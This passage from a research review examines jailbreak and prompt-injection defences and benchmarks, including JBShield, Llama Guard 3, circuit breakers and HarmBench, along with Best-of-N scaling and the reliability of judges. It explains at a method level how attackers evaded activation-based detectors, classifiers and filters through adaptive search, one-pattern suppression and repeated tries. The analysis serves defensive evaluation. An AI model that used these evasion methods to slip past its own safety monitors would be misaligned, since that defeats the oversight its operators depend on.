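Later defences have examined the activity a prompt causes inside the model, rather than just its text. One of these, JBShield, checks for two patterns, one typical of harmful requests and one typical of jailbreaks, and flags a prompt only if both are strong enough. A second component then steers the model's internal state towards a safe answer. The designers reported a 0% attack success rate on Llama 3 8B, including against an attack they had adapted to the defence.

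Derya and Sunar tried again with full access to the model's weights and JBShield's settings. Their first attack only weakened the model's tendency to refuse, and just 6 of its 98 candidate strings both got past the detector and obtained a harmful answer. But JBShield raises an alarm only when it detects both patterns, so an attacker only has to suppress one. Their final attack suppressed the pattern for harmful requests as well as the refusals. It succeeded 53.4% of the time against the detector alone and 30.7% when the second component was also running. Recalibrating the detector with more or fewer examples left the success rate against it between 43.6% and 64.1%.

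Those percentages leave out requests for which the search produced no candidate string. The combined attack produced 88 strings for 100 requests, so its 53.4% success rate means it succeeded on 47 of the 100. A simpler version that attacked only the detector produced 94 strings and succeeded with half of them, also 47. Derya and Sunar present the combined attack as stronger, but by this count it obtained no more harmful answers, so most of its success seems to come from the hole in the detector's rule.

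They also propose a replacement that checks the model's activity at three layers and five token positions. Their best attack on it succeeded 7% of the time and took 13 times as many steps. That is encouraging, but like JBShield's earlier 0%, the result comes from the people who designed the defence. The replacement also caught only 58% of the prompts from PAIR, an automated attack from 2023 that generates natural-sounding text.

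JBShield's rule was unusually easy to exploit, but other detectors of this kind have failed too. Derya and Sunar describe work by Bailey and colleagues, who searched for inputs that led to a harmful answer while keeping the model's internal activity indistinguishable from that on a harmless prompt. They got past several leading detectors this way, including ones that measured how unusual the activity was across thousands of dimensions, which one might have hoped were too many for an attacker to control at once.

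Bailey and colleagues' attack adjusts embeddings, so the attacker needs the model's weights. Anyone can download these for an open-weight model. Anthropic monitors Claude's internal activity with a probe, but outsiders don't have Claude's weights, so they would need another method, such as developing the attack on a different model and hoping it also works on Claude. The result therefore casts the most doubt on relying on such detectors in models that people can download.

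### Llama Guard 3 and SafeHarbor

Attackers don't always need that much access. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) tested two safeguards against AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, attack programs that could only send prompts, read the replies and try again within a fixed number of queries. One safeguard was Llama Guard 3, a separate model from Meta that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The other was SafeHarbor, which looks up relevant safety rules in a collection and applies them to each request. The targets were three recent open-weight models from China. The table gives the attacks' success rates on HarmBench.

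| Attack and model | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | SafeHarbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98.0% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, GLM-5.2 | 30.3% | 29.3% | 23.1% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo, Kimi K3 | 19.4% | 16.6% | 12.2% |
| X-Teaming, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 39.9% | 35.2% |
| X-Teaming, GLM-5.2 | 15.6% | 14.9% | 10.1% |
| X-Teaming, Kimi K3 | 28.1% | 15.6% | 13.9% |

In the first row, Llama Guard 3 gave almost no protection against AutoDAN-Turbo, with a defence success rate of about 0.001. On the same model, it had done well against attackers who didn't adapt. It cut the success rate of plain harmful requests from 25.9% to 2.8%, a defence success rate of 0.89, and that of ready-made adversarial prompts from 25.6% to 8.2%, a defence success rate of 0.68.

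In the last row, by contrast, both safeguards prevented around half of X-Teaming's successes on Kimi K3, even though the attack was refining its prompts against them. A reader who saw only the DeepSeek results would conclude that these safeguards are worthless against a persistent attacker, whereas this row alone makes them look fairly useful.

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of safeguard. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98% of requests against an undefended DeepSeek-V4-Flash but only 19% against an undefended Kimi K3. Some of a defence's apparent strength or weakness in these studies may therefore come from the model it protects.

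Le and colleagues are promoting a competing defence, which turns each successful attack into a written rule for next time, so they have a reason to be content with poor results for rival defences. They report that their defence held AutoDAN-Turbo to a 17.8% success rate on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. However, their figures for the rival defences on the other two models do little to support their argument.

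### How representative are these failures?

Excluding ordinary safety training, unlearning and prompt injection, the studies above retested nine jailbreak defences: R2D2, circuit breakers, Cygnet, latent adversarial training, DERTA, RPO, JBShield, Llama Guard 3 and SafeHarbor. Each did much worse in at least one later test than in an earlier one. This pattern may not hold for jailbreak defences in general, for three reasons.

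The way researchers choose which defences to attack may inflate the failure rate. Nasr and colleagues chose well-known defences that covered a range of techniques, and Derya and Sunar chose a detector whose design they could see how to exploit. Researchers who attack a defence and fail also have less to publish. Nasr and colleagues disclose that they left out a group of systems that includes CaMeL. These systems settle on a plan of action before the model reads any untrusted material, so planted instructions can't change the plan, and the attack would have been bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. The omission was reasonable because such systems can handle only some tasks, but the result of twelve defences broken out of twelve depends on it. CaMeL guards against prompt injection, and its method doesn't carry over to jailbreaks, where the hostile text is the user's own request.

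None of these studies covers a sample drawn from a full list of published defences or reports what share of them has been retested, so their results can't be used to calculate an overall failure rate. A review of jailbreak defences comparable to the ICLR 2018 review of image defences would have to include defences that look hard to beat as well as those with an obvious weak point.

Six of the nine were tested on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current commercial standards. Several of the prompt injection detectors are even smaller. The version of PromptGuard in the human competition, for example, has 86 million parameters. A larger classifier might recognise disguised requests that a small one misses. The failures aren't confined to academic prototypes, since Model Armor is a commercial product and Llama Guard 3 is a ready-made safeguard from a large company. But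 none of these studies tested the strongest jailbreak safeguards in commercial use, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers.

**Access** is the weakest of the three reasons. Schwinn and Geisler, Bailey and colleagues, and Derya and Sunar all needed the model's weights, and Nasr and colleagues' attack on the two jailbreak defences used output probabilities. A developer who keeps both secret could dismiss all of those results. However, Li and colleagues' red teamers beat circuit breakers, Cygnet, latent adversarial training and DERTA using only a chat window, and Le and colleagues' programs only sent prompts and read replies. JBShield is the only one of the nine defences whose failure depends entirely on an attacker who can see inside the model.

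## What do the surveys and benchmarks show?

The retests described so far used different attacks, requests and models, so we can't use their results to rank the defences. A benchmark allows a fairer comparison by testing every defence in the same way. Its designers collect harmful requests, apply a set of attacks to them, send the resulting prompts to several models with and without defences, and have a judge score the answers. In benchmarks from 2024 to 2026, no single defence was best on every measure, and combinations of filters stopped more attacks than single filters did. But most of these benchmarks used known attacks that weren't tailored to the defence, so a determined attacker could succeed much more often than the published rates suggest.

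### HarmBench and JailbreakBench

These two benchmarks date from 2024, and the models they first tested are obsolete. But researchers still use the benchmarks' requests and judges, including in two of the newer studies below.

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found at least nine different test set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks. The papers differed in how long an answer the model could write, and that setting alone could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. *HarmBench* fixes the length at 512 tokens and contains 510 harmful requests. Of these, 200 are self-contained, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with background documents and 110 come with an image. The documents and images make a request harder to satisfy with a search engine. For example, published papers describe how to make cocaine, but comparing several methods to find the one easiest to hide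 takes much more work.

HarmBench also tested the judges on awkward cases, such as an answer that starts with a refusal and then helps anyway, and many judges from earlier papers failed. It then ran 18 attacks on 33 models and defences. No attack worked well on every target, no defence held up against every attack, and larger models weren't harder to jailbreak. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes HarmBench as useful for developing attacks and defences side by side. Andriushchenko and colleagues' templates later broke R2D2, the defence developed through this process, on every request they tried.

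*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is smaller, with 100 harmful requests in ten categories, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. For example, a request for a business plan for a fake charity is paired with a question about businesses that have illegally used charitable donations. A defence that refuses both is probably reacting to keywords. The benchmark also includes five ready-made defences, a public leaderboard and an archive of successful jailbreak prompts, so that others can repeat the tests.

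Mazeika and colleagues standardised the attacks in HarmBench, which makes results easy to compare. Chao and colleagues deliberately didn't do this in JailbreakBench, because they thought a proper test needs an attack tailored to the defence. Most later benchmarks have followed HarmBench in standardising attacks.

### Which defences did best?

Xu and colleagues found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks and surveys evaluated attacks by success rate alone. They propose the Security Cube, a set of measures for attacks, defences and judges. Besides an attack's success rate, it covers how consistently the attack works, how well its prompts transfer to other models, how far they shift a model's internal state, and how much computation the attack takes. For a defence, it covers the defence success rate defined earlier, the effect on ordinary tasks and the extra computation.

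One of the new measures shows whether an attack exploits a quirk of a few models or a weakness that many share. If an attack has success rates α₁ to α_N on N models, its concentration is

C = Σᵢ (αᵢ / Σⱼ αⱼ)²

An attack that works on only one model scores 1, and one that works equally well on all N models scores 1/N. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models, so the minimum was 0.1, and every attack scored between 0.11 and 0.16. An attack that worked equally well on about six of the ten models and never on the rest would score 0.16, so none of these attacks depended on one model's quirks.

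The number of tokens the attacks used varied far more. On Llama 3 8B, Andriushchenko and colleagues' random search succeeded on 97% of requests but used about 444,000 tokens on average. An attack that disguises the request as a code-completion task succeeded on 57.5% and used about 900 tokens. A ranking by success rate alone would not show this roughly 500-fold difference in token use.

Xu and colleagues then tested five defences, one at a time, on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The table gives each defence's median success rate across the 13 attacks and its worst result against any attack on either model.

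| Defence | How it works | Median, Mistral | Median, Llama | Worst result | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard | Reads the model's internal state and blocks suspicious prompts | 100% | 100% | 20% | 3.2 s |
| Circuit breakers | Retrains the model | 71% | 87% | 23% | 0.2 s |
| Llama Guard | Screens text with a separate model | 87% | 67% | 0% | 0.8 s |
| SelfReminder | Adds safety instructions to the system prompt | 16% | 94% | 0% | 1.4 s |
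| Aligner | Rewrites the model's answer | 39% | 33% | 0% | 29.7 s |

Hidden State Guard was clearly the best defence. On both models, it prevented at least 96% of the successes of eleven of the 13 attacks. It prevented less than half for each of the other two, an attack that spreads the request over several turns and one that translates it into other languages. However, none of the 13 attacks was designed to fool a detector that reads internal states. Researchers who had a model's weights and did target such detectors, including JBShield, got past them. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this type of defence still needs to be tested against attacks designed to fool it.

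SelfReminder's results depended heavily on the model. It added the same kind of instructions to prompts for Llama and Mistral, but under attack Llama mostly followed them and Mistral mostly didn't. A developer can't assume that a prompt-based defence that works on one model will work on another.

The defences other than Aligner did little damage to the model's performance on ordinary tasks. But those tasks were mostly mathematics and logic, plus questions about American football, so they would not have revealed a filter that wrongly blocked questions about medicine or computer security.

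In *PandaGuard*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 19 attacks and nine defences on 49 models. They used the same small model to write the prompts for every attack that needed one, so that no attack would have the advantage of a stronger model. Defences typically cut the average success rate by a third to a half. Some lowered the quality of ordinary answers by up to 25%. SmoothLLM, which runs the model on several altered copies of the prompt, used up to five times as many tokens.

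The strongest defences in this test also tended to lower answer quality the most. SelfDefense, in which a model checks the text for harm, stopped many attacks but noticeably lowered quality. A filter that blocks improbable strings of text preserved quality but stopped fewer attacks. Another defence uses a second model to paraphrase the prompt before it reaches the target model, which Shen and colleagues considered a practical compromise.

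Both teams also found that newer models aren't necessarily safer. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the 13 attacks had an average success rate of 17% on OpenAI's o1-mini, from 2024. The rate was 62% on Alibaba's much larger Qwen3-235B, from 2025, the same as on Mistral 7B, from 2023. Shen and colleagues found some Qwen3 models less safe than the older Qwen2.5. They also found that larger models of the same generation tended to be safer, while Mazeika and colleagues had found no relationship between size and safety.

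The safer new models may have seen HarmBench's requests during training. To test whether this explained their lower attack success rates, Xu and colleagues trained two older models on HarmBench. The older models' average attack success rate fell by 28 percentage points on HarmBench and by 26 on a fresh set of requests. The rate was still 32%, compared with 20% for the best newer models, so exposure to the benchmark probably explains only part of the newer models' advantage.

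Xu and colleagues also conclude that work on defences lags far behind work on attacks. Their catalogue lists 34 attacks and 20 defences, but they chose the entries as representative examples, so the ratio is only weak evidence about the literature as a whole. At least one other toolkit, AISafetyLab, covers more defences (16) than attacks (13).

### Does combining defences help?

Until recently, surveys almost always tested defences one at a time, although commercial systems use several at once. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) tested combinations, starting from 19 attacks and 15 defences. It covered only attacks that use a single message and need no access to the model's internals.

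They first ran the attacks on six undefended models, giving every attack in a group the same number of tries, and kept five of the strongest. Next, they measured how much each defence, or group of defences at the same stage, lowered the quality of ordinary answers, and dropped those that lowered it most. They then ran the five attacks against the remaining defences. Finally, they combined the best defences across stages.

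The table shows some of the results. The reduction in attack success is an average over the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two models from 2023. The change in quality was measured on three newer models, with another model judging their answers.

| Defence | Reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard on prompts | 54.0% | −0.8% | – |
| WildGuard on prompts | 79.9% | −9.6% | – |
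| PromptGuard and WildGuard on prompts | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |
| Two filters on prompts, two on answers | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.5 s |
| Two filters on prompts, safety instructions, three filters on answers | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.2 s |

Combining defences clearly helped. The four-filter combination stopped more attacks than WildGuard alone and lowered answer quality slightly less. On its own, RPO, one of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, lowered quality by 16.3% and reduced attack success by only 2.2%, even though nobody had tuned these attacks to it.

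The filters also tended to miss the same attacks. In the four-filter combination, the pair of prompt filters let through about 18% of the successful attacks when tested alone, and the pair of answer filters about 16%. If their mistakes were unrelated, about 3% would get past both pairs, but 5.4% did. This calculation is rough because the figures are averages over different attacks, but it suggests that a developer can't estimate a combination's strength by multiplying the failure rates of its parts.

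Luo and Han repeated the test on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with requests from HarmBench. The largest combination reduced attack success by 100% and 96.3%, respectively, and answer quality hardly changed. But it blocked about 8% of 250 harmless prompts that sound risky, while the undefended models refused none. PromptGuard and WildGuard together blocked only 1.2% of these prompts but lowered answer quality by 6% to 10%. The two measures of usefulness therefore rank the combinations differently, so a developer needs to look at both.

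Luo and Han acknowledge that they selected attacks for their strength against undefended models, which is an important limitation. This would have excluded attacks that were mediocre against undefended models but good at fooling filters. They thought that choosing attacks to suit each defence would look like cherry-picking, and that testing every attack on every defence would take too many resources. Both concerns are reasonable, but the selection makes their 97.4% figure weak evidence of how the filters would perform against an attacker who knows about them.

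### MLCommons and the resilience gap

In October 2026 MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published a test that compares each model with itself. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent every model the same harmful requests twice, first in plain form and then disguised by a jailbreak. They define the resilience gap as

resilience gap = share of safe answers to plain requests − share of safe answers under attack

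A gap of 10 points means the attacks raised the share of unsafe answers by 10 percentage points. An ordinary attack success rate doesn't separate the unsafe answers an attack causes from those the model would have given anyway.

The team tested eight open-weight models, chosen mainly by number of downloads. Three had 31 billion parameters or fewer, which MLCommons calls "accessible", and five were larger. The 264 requests covered eleven types of harm, with 24 for each. The team ran twelve attacks, all known techniques that use a single message, but left one out of the results because the automated judge couldn't handle it. MLCommons keeps the prompts secret so that developers can't train on them.

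The models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of requests under attack, a gap of 7.57 points. The gap averaged about 21 points for the three smaller, accessible models. If all eight models count equally, the average for the five larger ones must be close to zero. Three of those five, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave unsafe answers less often under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues treat the difference between small and large models as preliminary because they tested so few models.

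A negative gap means that fewer of a model's answers were marked unsafe for jailbreaks than for plain requests. This was possible because the models already answered some of the plain requests, and disguising a request can lower the number of answers marked unsafe. Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 15 of 100 plain requests, and the count falls to 10 when an attack encodes them. The gap is then −5 points. The model may be unable to decode some requests and reply with something harmless. A more capable model may recognise the disguise and refuse because of it. Or the model may give a harmful answer in code, which the judge fails to read and marks as safe. Maple and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation applied to their three models.

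The way the team chose its requests made negative gaps more likely. It screened about 12,000 requests on twelve models, kept only those that at least two models had answered unsafely, and among these favoured the ones that most models had handled safely. Some unsafe answers to the plain requests were therefore to be expected.

The gap is also a net figure. If an attack breaks ten refusals but causes ten new ones, the gap is zero, even though the attacker gets ten answers the model would otherwise have withheld. A negative gap is therefore weak evidence that a model resists jailbreaks.

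Averaging over attacks also hides how much their success rates differ. Under role-play and template attacks, 35.7% of answers were unsafe, and under attacks that ask for the answer in a structured format, 32.8% were. With encodings and small wording changes, only 12% to 15% were unsafe, barely above the rate for plain requests. A real attacker would use the stronger methods.

The results by type of harm are more worrying than the overall gap. For violent crime, 1.56% of answers to plain requests were unsafe (three out of 192), compared with 16.67% under attack. For weapons of mass harm, the unsafe share rose from 3.65% to 17.85%. For sexual content, which had the highest unsafe share for plain requests, it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. Under attack, the unsafe share was between about 15% and 23% for all eleven types of harm, so the attacks removed most of the models' extra protection against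 some of the gravest requests.

None of these percentages is precise. When the team checked its automated judge against human labels, the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe. At that error rate, it would have flagged at least 37.9% of any model's answers, about twice the rate it actually reported under attack. Its false-alarm rate in the benchmark must have been lower, but nobody knows by how much.

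### Why known attacks give only a lower bound

A model is vulnerable on a request if any attack within the attacker's means would work, but a benchmark includes only some of those attacks. If the results are judged correctly, the share of requests that the benchmark's attacks break may therefore understate, but can't overstate, the share that a real attacker could break. Chao and colleagues make the same point about prompts that attackers develop on an undefended model and then try on a defended one. Benchmarks that average success rates across their attacks understate the danger further.

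The shortfall can be large. Luo and Han's collection includes Andriushchenko and colleagues' attack, but only as prompts developed on a substitute model. These prompts succeeded on 2% of requests with Llama 2 and 9% with GPT-4o, whereas Andriushchenko and colleagues had reached 100% on both by tailoring the attack to each model. The two studies used different requests and judges, and Luo and Han allowed only 15 tries per request, but those differences probably don't explain most of the drop from 100% to 2%.

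Xu and colleagues recorded a success rate of only 5% for the same attack on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they present as a sign of progress. But they didn't let attackers write the first words of the model's answer, a feature the original attack had relied on for most Claude models. The low rate may reflect the weaker attack as well as the stronger model.

How safe a model appears also depends on which attacks are used to test it. Shen and colleagues put GPT-4o's average attack success rate below 3%, while Luo and Han found one attack that worked on 98% of requests to GPT-4o within 36 tries. Part of the difference comes from scoring, since Shen and colleagues averaged over 19 attacks and counted only answers that got the judge's highest score. Even so, a developer who read only the lower figure would have badly underestimated the model's vulnerability.

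Benchmarks also become easier as developers learn from them. Maple and colleagues expect developers to train models to refuse prompts that look like known jailbreaks, which would improve the models' scores but might not protect them against new techniques. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's negative gap therefore may not mean that it resists new attacks. In Le and colleagues' tests, the adaptive attack program AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded on 98% of requests to an undefended model from the same family.

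## Why do defences look strong when they are first published?

The people who design a defence are usually the first to test it. They choose the attacks, the number of tries, the judge and the harmless requests, and each choice can make the defence look stronger than it is. The most damaging mistakes are using attacks that nobody has adapted to the defence and allowing too few tries. Faulty judges are a more complicated problem because they often overstate how well attacks worked, which makes the defence look weaker.

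### The Purple Problem

A defence can fail because its developer's definition of harm permits some harmful answers, or because the defence fails to enforce a sound definition under attack. Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, separated these causes by replacing the definition of harm with a rule nobody could dispute, that the model must never write the word "purple".

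Researchers collected 3,552 questions that would naturally be answered with the word "purple", such as what colour red and blue make, and trained three small 2023 models to avoid the word. Before this training, the models avoided it on 11% to 15% of the test questions. After training with the better of two methods, they avoided it on all of them.

Kim and colleagues then attacked the trained models with Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the white-box search for strings to add to a prompt. With these strings added, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. They next tried four extra defences on top of the training, testing each one with strings made before they added it and again with an attack adapted to it. The table shows how often the models avoided the word, as a range across the three models.

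| Extra defence | Ordinary questions | Strings made before the extra defence | Attack adapted to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0–3.5% | – |
| Training on attack strings | 99.3–100% | 100% | 0–8.7% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 100% | 99.6–100% | 10.2–37.5% |
| Showing the model examples of refusals | 100% | 0–100% | 0–6.7% |
| Blocking improbable text | 100% | 100% | 0–24.2% |

A designer who looked only at the third column could have published three of these four defences as near-perfect. Training on attack strings shows this most clearly. Kim and colleagues trained models on ten strings and tested them on ten new ones, and the models passed completely. But both sets of strings came from the same search against the same earlier model. When the researchers ran the search again on the retrained models, the protection almost vanished.

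Since the definition is perfect, every failure in the last column is a failure of enforcement. This suggests that describing harm more precisely won't be enough to fix jailbreaks. However, the attacker had the models' weights and needed the model to produce only one word. Someone who wants help with a weapon needs a long and correct answer, which gives a defence more chances to work. The defences also made the attack harder. On one model, the search needed a 20-token string and 100 steps before any training, at least 100 tokens and 500 steps after the first round, and 300 tokens and 2,300 steps after the second.

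A filter that searches the finished answer for "purple" would solve the problem. Kim and colleagues found that the same trick "solves" real benchmarks. DecodingTrust, for example, uses an automatic classifier to decide whether a model's text is toxic. Five models had toxicity rates between 32% and 92%, and all five rates fell to 0% when the researchers used that classifier as an output filter. Such a filter enforces the benchmark's definition perfectly, but a perfect score doesn't show that the definition is good. When the target is real harm rather than the word "purple", an attacker can look for harmful answers that the classifier fails to recognise.

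Designers can make up for the limits of generic attacks by tuning at least one attack against the finished defence, with full knowledge of how it works, and repeating this after every change. They can also release the defence so that others can attack it. The history of image classifiers suggests that release matters more, because designers who tuned attacks against their own defences still missed attacks that outsiders found.

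### How much does adaptation add?

Two studies from 2026 help measure the gap between static and adaptive results. Both deal mainly with prompt injection, a related threat, so their percentages don't carry over to jailbreaks, though tests of jailbreak defences probably have the same flaws.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven defences on two small open-weight models. For each defence, it compared the most successful of a benchmark's fixed attacks with the most successful of several adaptive attacks, whose instructions were revised in response to what the assistant did. On Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across defences was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the adaptive rate was 11.5 percentage points higher than the fixed rate. PIGuard, MELON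 and MetaSecAlign were among the strongest defences against fixed attacks, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them up to 50% of the time.

The comparison has a serious weakness, because He and colleagues ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but, to save money, ran the adaptive ones on a "vulnerable subset" of 40. If those 40 were easier to attack than the rest, part of the gap comes from the choice of cases. Running the fixed attacks on the same 40 would show whether this happened. Still, there is little doubt that adaptive attacks do better, since Nasr and colleagues found far larger gaps on a stronger model.

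He et al. attribute the gap to what the defences learn. Most check whether text looks like a known injection, and designers often train them on a handful of templates, so an attacker can evade them by changing the wording while keeping the same goal. He et al. propose training the defended model on attacks written by another model, which is rewarded for variety as well as success, and teaching the defended model to check each action against the user's original task. They report average attack success rates of 2.9% and 3.8% under six adaptive attacks. These results are promising, but they come from the defence's own designers.

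The second study covers newer and much stronger models. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), a benchmark presented at the machine learning conference ICML, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios. In one, the attacker tries to get a forged score accepted in a review of research papers. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and kept a memory of earlier ones, while the defender started each round without one.

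| Defender | Success in round 1 | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

All three models would have looked almost invulnerable if the researchers had scored only the first round. The attack success rate was still rising when they stopped at 15 rounds.

This table mixes two advantages, because an attacker in round 15 has had more tries and has learned from them. Jain and colleagues separated the two in three of the scenarios. With 15 tries each, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers who couldn't won none. The sample is small, but nearly all of the gain here came from learning.

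As a test of a fixed collection of attacks, the messages from 62 successful contests were replayed unchanged. They succeeded again in 67% of trials on the model they came from, but in only 12% on the other two models. A designer who borrows attacks developed on another model may therefore miss most of those that would work on the model being defended.

How strong a defence looks also depends on the test cases. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defender's instructions, telling it to trust the original task over later, contradictory additions. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 41% to 26%. In the two scenarios that relied on fake authority, successful attacks fell from 23 out of 90 to none. In a scenario about keeping a password secret, they stayed at 18 out of 45. Depending on which scenarios the designers picked, the same paragraph could look like a complete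 defence or a useless one.

### What happens after a hundred tries?

If each jailbreak attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A designer who tried each request once would report an attack success rate of about 1%, while an attacker who used a simple program to try each request 100 times could expect harmful answers to nearly two thirds of them.

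Real tries don't fit this simple calculation exactly, partly because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose ten out of 100 requests have a 10% chance of being broken per try, and the other 90 have no chance. The average success rate for a single try is 1%, but after 100 tries it is only about 10%, because the attacker breaks only the ten weak requests. For a given average, any spread in difficulty lowers the result below what the simple calculation gives.

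Tries can also duplicate one another. If a model answers the same prompt the same way every time, 100 tries amount to one. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) therefore recommends dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of tries. A result near 1 means that almost every try produced a different response. By contrast, attackers who learn, like those in Jain and colleagues' contests, can do much better than the simple sum predicts.

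Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured the effect of repeated attempts. Their attack needs only black-box access. It makes random changes to the surface of a request, such as odd capital letters, and keeps trying until the model gives a harmful answer. It doesn't use the result of one try to choose the next. They ran it on 159 requests from HarmBench and had people check every answer that the automated judge flagged as harmful.

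Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in 2024, gave a harmful answer to one of 159 requests (0.6%) when asked each once in plain words. If every request had a 0.6% chance per try, the success rate would be about 45% after 100 tries and practically 100% after 10,000. The attack actually reached 41% after 100 tries and 78% after 10,000. The estimate was roughly right at 100 tries but much too high at 10,000, when only the difficult requests were left.

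Running the attack on GPT-4o with 100 tries per request cost about $9 for the whole set and succeeded on half of the requests. With 10,000 tries per request, it also succeeded on 52% of requests to a model with circuit breakers, a defence whose designers had reported attack success rates near zero. More tries were enough to expose that defence's weakness, even though nobody had tailored the attack's random changes to it.

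Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate followed an approximate power law in the number of tries N:

−log(ASR) = a · N^(−b)

Here ASR is the attack success rate as a fraction, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. The left side is 0 when every request succeeds and grows as the success rate falls. The Claude figures of 41% and 78% imply that b is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in tries roughly halves the left side. The formula then gives about 62% at 1,000 tries and 88% at 100,000. Hughes and colleagues used such fits to predict the success rate at 10,000 tries from the first 1,000, with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text, but the forecasts were consistently too low for the models that were easiest to jailbreak.

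Why should a power law appear at all? For a single request with success chance p, the chance that k independent tries all fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially and therefore much faster than any power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed that the slower decline comes from averaging over requests. Suppose the chances p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average failure rate after k tries is then

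∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1/(k + 1)

which is a power law for large k, even though every individual request follows an exponential. The requests with p close to zero keep the average up, and the exponent b depends on how many of them there are. This also explains an exception in Hughes and colleagues' data. Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law, because the attack eventually broke every request and no stubborn ones remained.

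This work can be used to estimate the effect of a large attack without running one. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried each request 100 times, estimated how the chances p varied, and predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries. Their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random surface changes did worse than a rival attack on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A designer who chose an attack by its success on single tries could therefore test the defence with the one that is weaker over many tries.

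More recent work casts doubt on the power law itself. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) made up to 10,000 tries at each of 400 requests and found that the exponent wasn't constant. On one model, it rose from about 0.1 at two tries to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 tries. If that holds generally, a power law fitted to a small test will underestimate the success of a large attack, as Hughes and colleagues' forecasts did. Biroli proposes a formula in which the exponent slowly rises. Fitted to 100 tries, it predicted the share of requests still unbroken at up to 10,000 tries to within a factor of about 1.2, while Feng and colleagues' method was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

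Biroli also suggests why the average failure rate of attacks reportedly switches from a power law to an exponential at very large budgets. Once an attack has broken nearly all the requests in a limited test set, the average depends on the hardest one, and the failure rate on any single request falls exponentially. The switch may therefore result from small test sets. These experiments used only small open-weight models, and most of them altered the models' embeddings instead of the text, so the formula may not hold for commercial systems.

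Whichever formula is right, designers can report attack success rates at several budgets, say 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 tries, along with the number of successes for each request. Readers can then see whether the success rate has levelled off. Forecasts for budgets more than ten times the largest one tested deserve caution until someone has checked them on leading models.

### How reliable are the judges?

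The judge's mistakes also add up over repeated tries. Suppose a model refuses every request, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its refusals as harmful. If those mistakes are independent, the attack will appear to have succeeded on 63% of requests after 100 tries at each.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports evidence that this happens. Human labellers rated 6,642 answers that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, and found only 1,437 (22%) harmful. In one comparison, the random-changes attack had the highest measured success rate, but the lowest after a correction for the share of flags that were genuine. This casts doubt on later studies that ran Hughes and colleagues' attack with an automatic judge alone, but not on the original results, because Hughes and colleagues checked flagged answers by hand.

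The paper's title comes from a test of four other judges on a selection of these answers, half harmful and half harmless. The judges were right only slightly more than half the time. HarmBench's classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain requests. Combining several judges didn't help much, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

Judges did much better in another study. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time on the first set and 95.2% on the second. HarmBench's classifier, the only one of the six also among the four judges above, agreed 88.3% of the time on the first set.

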